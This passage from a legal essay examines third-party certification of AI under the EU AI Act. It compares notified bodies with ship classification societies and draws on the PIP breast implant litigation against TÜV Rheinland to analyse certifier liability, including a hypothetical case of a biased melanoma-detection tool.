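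It is unclear whether there will be enough qualified bodies. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that a shortage of assessors could hinder the Act (reported in Taylor 2025, *Euro Roundup*). The EU cited late standards and the slow creation of national assessment frameworks among its reasons for the July 2026 changes.

Those changes give existing product assessors some help. For instance, a body that already certifies medical devices may assess the AI in them if its current designation included a check of its independence and competence. The body must still apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble, this arrangement lasts 18 months, so it would end about six months before the duties for AI in products begin. It gives these bodies time to prepare, but enough of them must still qualify by August 2028.

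### De Bruyne's chapter and the comparison with ships

De Bruyne worked on AI, liability and certification as a postdoctoral researcher at Ghent University. His chapter "Third-party certification and artificial intelligence" appeared in a book edited by Kalpokas and Kalpokienė (2023), *Intelligent and Autonomous*. According to its subtitle, the chapter offers "some considerations" on the Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. It came out before lawmakers adopted the final Act and later amended it. His work on ships also helps in judging the current rules, but only by analogy, and the comparisons that follow are not his.

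One difference is that a classification society inspects ships against detailed technical rules it wrote itself, while a notified body has to apply legal requirements written by others. The standards that should make those requirements specific are late. One of them is *prEN 18286*, a draft on quality management published by ELOT, the Greek standards organisation. It would let a medical device manufacturer build the AI requirements into its existing quality system. But a quality management standard cannot determine what failure rate is acceptable.

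This matters for De Bruyne's theory, which depends on courts being able to recognise careless work. The judges in *Bathurst* could do so easily, because a simple calculation exposed the rating agency's mistake. A court reviewing an AI assessment would find this harder if no standard specified which tests to run or what result was good enough. The rule for biometric systems makes this worse. Providers must use a notified body mainly when standards are missing or when they have not fully followed them, which is also when it is hardest to say what a competent assessor should have done. Once good standards exist, providers who follow them can skip the outside assessment.

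Defects in AI can also be harder to detect. A surveyor who looked in the right place could have found the *Linda*'s corrosion or the holes in the *Sundancer*'s bulkhead. An AI system's defect may be only a tendency to give wrong answers in certain situations, with no faulty part to find, and an assessor has to infer that tendency from a sample of tests.

The assessor may need a large sample to detect a rare error. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a system makes a dangerous error once in every 10,000 uses, and the assessor runs 1,000 independent tests under realistic conditions. The chance of seeing no error is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The assessor would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If customers used the system a million times, they would experience about 100 dangerous errors.

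Even a large sample helps only if it resembles real use. An assessor who relies on the provider's data may miss the same groups of patients or lighting conditions that the provider missed. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says that notified bodies will need access to manufacturers' data and, if necessary, to high-quality independent data for additional tests. It predicts that the European Health Data Space, a planned system for sharing health data, will come too late for the start of the high-risk duties. Those duties have since been postponed, so the gap may now be smaller.

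Both kinds of certificate can become outdated. A ship corrodes gradually between surveys, but an update can change an AI system's behaviour overnight for every user. The notified body relies mainly on the provider to report changes, and the provider first has to recognise that a change could affect compliance. Periodic audits are a check on this, but *Annex VII* does not set how often they take place.

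AI assessors have some advantages over ship surveyors. They can run the same test thousands of times without needing a dry dock, and they can simulate dangerous situations. One assessment can also cover every copy of a system, while a surveyor inspects one ship at a time. By De Bruyne's economic reasoning, this wider coverage makes thorough inspection more worthwhile, because the cost is spread over many users and a missed defect can harm all of them.

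The closest parallel to shipping is a new arrangement in the July 2026 amendments. The AI Office, part of the Commission, becomes responsible for outside assessments of certain systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model. That group excludes products, which leaves biometric systems. The Commission must entrust the assessments to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, but the provider pays the notified body directly. A classification society is in a similar position when it inspects a ship for a flag state at the shipowner's expense. The same notified body could also assess that provider's other systems under an ordinary contract, and would then have the kind of double role that De Bruyne wants to reconsider in shipping. The Commission can at least withdraw the work immediately if the body does it badly.

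### Certificates and audits outside the mandatory route

A company can seek a certificate even where the Act does not require one. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence*, which describes a European technical report on AI conformity assessment, lists AI systems, data, designs, claims, organisations and people among the things an assessor can examine. A certificate for one of these may give little information about the others.

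The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its use or development of AI, and a company can hire an auditor to certify that it meets them. A business customer might reasonably take the certificate as evidence that a supplier has procedures for dealing with AI risks. But a hospital that wants to know whether a particular diagnostic tool misses tumours needs a test of the tool. European accreditation bodies make a similar distinction. Jacobs and colleagues report that these bodies prefer to accredit assessors for *Annex VII* under a standard for product certifiers, because the procedure involves more than an audit of a management system.

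General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, do not need a certificate from a notified body either. The Act requires conformity assessments only for high-risk systems, and the Commission alone supervises the models. Some developers let outside evaluators test their models anyway. An evaluator who reports what a model can do, without attesting that it meets a standard, is not a third-party certifier in the strict sense. Regulators and customers may still rely on the report, and they find it as hard as a cargo owner does to judge how careful the inspection was.

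The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits. Under the EU's amending regulation, the Commission starts from those audits and the platform's own risk assessment when it examines AI systems built into the service. Voluntary AI certificates, such as ISO/IEC 42001, could become as hard to do without as ships' class certificates if insurers or large customers refused to deal with companies that lacked them.

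## Who would have to pay if a certified AI system caused harm?

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest, so no court has yet had to decide whether a notified body is liable for approving a harmful AI system under the Act. The closest precedent is the litigation over breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). The German certifier TÜV Rheinland assessed the implants as a notified body under the EU's Medical Devices Directive, which used much the same system of outside assessment.

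### The implants that TÜV Rheinland approved

PIP's application to TÜV described implants filled with a medical silicone gel from the supplier Nusil. From October 2002, PIP filled many of them with a cheaper industrial gel instead. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. Health authorities advised women to have the implants removed, because they could rupture early and the gel caused inflammation. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants by then. PIP had used the industrial gel at random, so a woman could only find out which gel she had by having surgery.

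PIP was bankrupt, so the women sued clinics, surgeons, PIP's insurer, health authorities and TÜV. *Liability in the Medical Sector* (2016), by De Bruyne and Cedric Vanleenhove, discusses these lawsuits, and Verbruggen and van Leeuwen list it among the detailed accounts of them. The article came out before the highest courts had decided whether TÜV was at fault. The case fits De Bruyne's general theory, since TÜV could check PIP's purchases far more cheaply than patients could check their implants.

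One of the patients, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in Germany in 2008 and claimed €40,000 from TÜV. TÜV's auditors had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and had never examined an implant. Schmitt argued that a surprise visit or a look at the delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. A district court dismissed her claim, partly because she could not prove that her implants contained industrial gel. The appeal court held that TÜV owed patients no duty because the assessment existed to get the manufacturer's products onto the market. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU Court of Justice what the directive required and whom it protected.

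On 16 February 2017, the EU judges held in *Schmitt* (case C-219/15) that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But it must work with due diligence and stay alert, and if it has evidence that a device may not comply, it must take the necessary steps. The judges also held, contrary to the German appeal court, that the notified body's assessment is also meant to protect patients.

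That did not give Schmitt a right to damages. The barristers Palmer and Campbell (2017) point out in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the judges left direct liability to the national courts. EU law only requires that national rules treat such claims no worse than similar domestic ones and do not make them practically impossible.

### Why TÜV lost in France and won in Germany

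The German Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. According to *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026), a working paper on outside assessors of AI, the court thought TÜV could rely on PIP's documents and did not have to check what was in the implants.

In France, a Toulon court held TÜV liable in 2013 and awarded each claimant €3,000. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed this in 2015, but France's highest court annulled that reversal in October 2018. According to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the Aix judges should have asked whether PIP's accounts would have shown that it bought far too little Nusil gel for the implants it sold.

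The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence ruled against TÜV in February 2021, in a separate group of cases. According to its press release, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the judges accepted the claims of 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others whose documents did not show that they had the certified model. A Paris appeal court also held TÜV liable that May.

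TÜV appealed against both judgments. The Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault in the Aix case (*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*, 2023). A criminal investigation had established that PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004, although it made about 20,000 implants that year. PIP had deleted its purchases of industrial gel from its database but had not added fake purchases of Nusil gel. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department, so they had access to the records that showed the mismatch. It should have led them to make an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the industrial gel only when they knew an audit was coming. Asking Nusil about its deliveries would also have exposed it.

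TÜV replied that matching gel orders with output was complex, since PIP bought many materials and kept stocks. It also argued that the implants' rupture rate had been about 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, in line with other manufacturers' rates. The judges still upheld the finding of fault, because the missing purchases were enough to support it. With AI too, a defect may show up in a provider's file long before it does in accident figures.

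A second ruling on the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), concerned the Paris judgment and is relevant to De Bruyne's worry about clients who pay their inspectors. The auditors, who came from TÜV's French sister company, played down problems they had found at PIP, recommended keeping the certificate and grew closer to PIP over the years. According to TÜV's grounds of appeal, the Paris judges had noted that one auditor attended a training course at PIP and that PIP got a 31% discount as a result.

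The second ruling also allowed women whose implants contained the wrong gel to recover damages for anxiety, even if the implants had not ruptured. Claimants outside the EU could recover as well, because people there also trust the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements.

The compensation amounts are not final. The Aix court had held TÜV liable for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began, so the Cour de cassation sent everything except the finding of fault to an appeal court in Lyon. TÜV Rheinland notes in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* that the parties could appeal again after Lyon, and that the criminal courts treated TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud. Reuters reported in *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) that an Aix judgment awarded 13 women an average of €16,555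 each.

Langenbucher attributes the different outcomes to legal doctrine and legal culture. French law has a general rule that anyone whose fault causes harm must pay for it. Under German law, liability depends on whether the defendant infringed a specific protected right or broke a law meant to protect people like the claimant.

But the courts also worked from different facts. The German appeal court thought the fraud too sophisticated for TÜV to discover, and Verbruggen and van Leeuwen likewise wrote that PIP had falsified invoices to make its purchases of medical gel look normal. The French judges relied on the investigators' finding that those records were genuine. If that finding is right, the German judges assessed a fraud harder to detect than the real one.

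The legal gap has also narrowed. In another implant case in 2020, the German Federal Court of Justice held that patients have no claim based on the certifier's contract but may have one in tort. A German patient who could present the French evidence might therefore do better today than Schmitt did.

### Insurance and fines under the AI Act

The AI Act does not give injured people a claim for damages against a notified body. Article 31(9) requires the body to carry liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself. Langenbucher notes that the Act does not specify whether the insurance must cover claims by the provider, third parties or both, but she thinks claims by the provider are more likely what is meant. Either way, the insurance pays only when some other law makes the body liable. Where a public authority acts as the notified body, a German claimant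 would have to sue the state, which she considers difficult.

Under Article 99, authorities can fine a notified body for breaching its main obligations, including the duty to follow the prescribed assessment procedure. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the body's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small firm. These fines may deter careless work, but the money does not go to the people harmed.

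Those people have to rely on national law. *External conformity assessment procedures for high-risk AI-systems*, a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology study by Winau, Kaiser and colleagues, analyses the 2021 draft of the Act and examines two possible claims in German law. One is based on a contract, which can sometimes protect an outsider if the service affects the outsider much as it affects the client and the client has an interest in that protection. The Federal Court of Justice rejected this for implants because the manufacturer hires the notified body to get access to the market. Winau and colleagues expect the same answer for AI.

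They see more promise in a claim that the notified body broke a protective law. The draft Act was meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and they argue that the assessment duties in Annex VII serve the people an AI system affects. One objection is that a biometric system may affect an unlimited number of people, so the body could not foresee how many claims it might face. Another is that the provider is already liable.

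Their main reply is that a body that wrongly refuses a certificate may owe the provider its lost profits. If it owes victims nothing when it wrongly approves a system, approval is the safer choice for the body. American rating agencies had the opposite incentive after the Dodd-Frank Act, when harsh ratings became the safer choice.

Winau and colleagues also model the market for certificates. Competition pushes the price down towards cost, and a body that approves everything without looking has the lowest costs, so it drives out careful competitors. Careless work stops being profitable only when

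*c* < (1 − α) × (*h* + *s*) × ϑ

Here *c* is the fee, 1 − α the share of providers whose systems do not comply, *h* the damages, *s* the fine, and ϑ the chance that the false certificate comes to light. With invented figures of a €50,000 fee, one non-compliant provider in ten, and a one-in-twenty chance of discovery, damages and fine together would have to exceed €10 million for the expected penalty to exceed the fee. A smaller sum would make inspection the cheaper option, because the expected penalty would only have to exceed what the body saves by not inspecting. If it saves €30,000, the threshold is €6 million. The maximum fine alone could reach that, but only if authorities were willing to impose such a large fine for one false certificate.

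Langenbucher is more sceptical of liability and argues against strict liability for AI assessors. The legal standards are still vague, so nobody can predict the outcome of a lawsuit, and insurance would be expensive. Assessors might protect themselves by demanding more than the law requires. They also see only part of a system, so someone else could often prevent the harm at lower cost. She prefers public testing methods and rules on independence. Her reasons apply less strongly to fault-based liability, at least when the assessor ignored a clear warning.

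### Can product liability law reach a certifier?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers software, including AI, and applies to products marketed or put into service after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving fault. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, courts can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not pure economic loss.

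The manufacturer of a defective component can also be liable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative, and in some cases against a warehouse service, distributor or online platform. Certifiers are not among these parties, and Langenbucher confirms that they do not count as manufacturers.

A certifier could come under the directive only if it also did something else, such as supplying a component, substantially modifying the product or selling it under its own name. A certification mark should not be enough, because it shows who tested the product, not who made it. The AI Act's independence rules bar a notified body from helping to build the system, but a voluntary auditor has no such restriction. If the auditor supplied a software filter that was built into the product and made the product defective, the auditor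 could be liable as the filter's manufacturer.

The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make it easier to sue when someone's fault caused harm through AI. It withdrew the proposal in October 2025. Langenbucher writes that the proposal would not have covered certifiers either, so claims against them still fall under national law.

A claim against the manufacturer is simpler, but it may not lead to compensation. PIP went bankrupt, and its insurance covered only harm in France. In 2020 the EU Court of Justice held that a patient in Germany could not rely on the EU's ban on nationality discrimination to claim on that insurance.

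### A diagnostic AI that misses cancers in one group

Suppose that in 2029 a notified body certifies an AI tool that checks photographs of skin for melanoma. The provider's file shows that the tool detects 93% of melanomas overall but only 61% in patients with dark skin, and the body does not ask about the difference. The tool then classifies a dark-skinned patient's melanoma as harmless, and the cancer spreads before a doctor finds it.

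The patient can argue from *Schmitt* that the certification body had evidence of a problem and did nothing. Her case on this point is stronger than the one against TÜV, because the problem here is visible in a single table, while TÜV's auditors would have had to compare two sets of records. The body could also have asked for more tests or run its own. It might reply that no standard sets a minimum detection rate for each group. That would be a better defence if it had at least restricted the tool's use or required a warning to doctors.

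Her injury is the kind of harm that medical device law and the AI Act are meant to prevent. The German Federal Court of Justice has already accepted that the older device rules protect patients, and under French law it does not matter whom the rule protects.

Causation is harder to establish for the AI tool. A visit to PIP would have exposed the fraud, but a careful assessment of the tool might only have led to a better version that still missed some cancers. If the provider had retrained the tool until it detected 90% of melanomas in her group, the new version would have missed 10% instead of 39%. Even if the old version had also missed all of those 10%, the new one would have caught at least 29 of every 39 cancers that the old one missed, or about 74%.

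A 74% chance would normally satisfy an English court, which has to decide only what is more likely than not. German courts generally require near certainty. French courts can award part of the damages for a lost chance. In every country, the patient would also have to show that an earlier diagnosis would have improved her outcome, and that the doctor would have acted on a correct result.

She would need the provider's file to prove any of this. In a claim under the Product Liability Directive, a court can order the provider to disclose evidence, but that rule does not apply to a tort claim against the notified body. In the French implant cases, the decisive records came from a criminal investigation. If the reversed burden of proof that De Bruyne proposed for ship certifiers were applied by analogy, the body would have to explain why it had accepted the 61%, but that would not settle what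 a retrained tool would have detected.

If the provider is solvent, she would probably claim from the provider alone. The provider could then try to recover some of the money from the notified body, but it would be in a weak position because it had produced the table itself.

### If the loss is only financial, or the audit was voluntary

Suppose a hospital notices the problem before anyone is hurt, stops using the tool and spends €300,000 on re-examining patients. The Product Liability Directive does not cover this loss. A German court would ask whether the assessment rules also protect a hospital's finances, which is doubtful, and a Dutch court would probably ask the same after *Duwbak Linda*. A French court could award damages, because the general rule on fault covers financial loss, as Winau and colleagues note. The Cour de cassation accepted in principle that distributors of PIP's implants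 could recover their losses from TÜV. Elsewhere, the hospital's best claim is likely to be against the provider, under the purchase contract.

If a voluntary auditor had approved the tool instead, the injured patient could no longer argue that the assessor broke a protective law. A German court would have to find that the auditor had taken on a general duty of care for patients' safety, which would depend on the facts. Under French law, the patient would again have to prove only fault, harm and a causal link. But the provider could have sold the tool without a voluntary audit, so the patient would have to show that the audit made a difference, for instance that her clinic would not have bought the tool without it.

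The hospital might have a better claim against a voluntary auditor than against a notified body. German law sometimes lets someone outside the contract sue an expert whose report was recognisably meant for their use too. According to Winau and colleagues, this rule did not help the implant patients because they could not see the certifier's work. An auditor who writes a report for a provider to show to hospitals is much closer to the kind of expert the rule covers. The auditor can reduce its risk of liability by stating what it tested and who may rely on the result, much as Moody's did in Australia after *Bathurst*.
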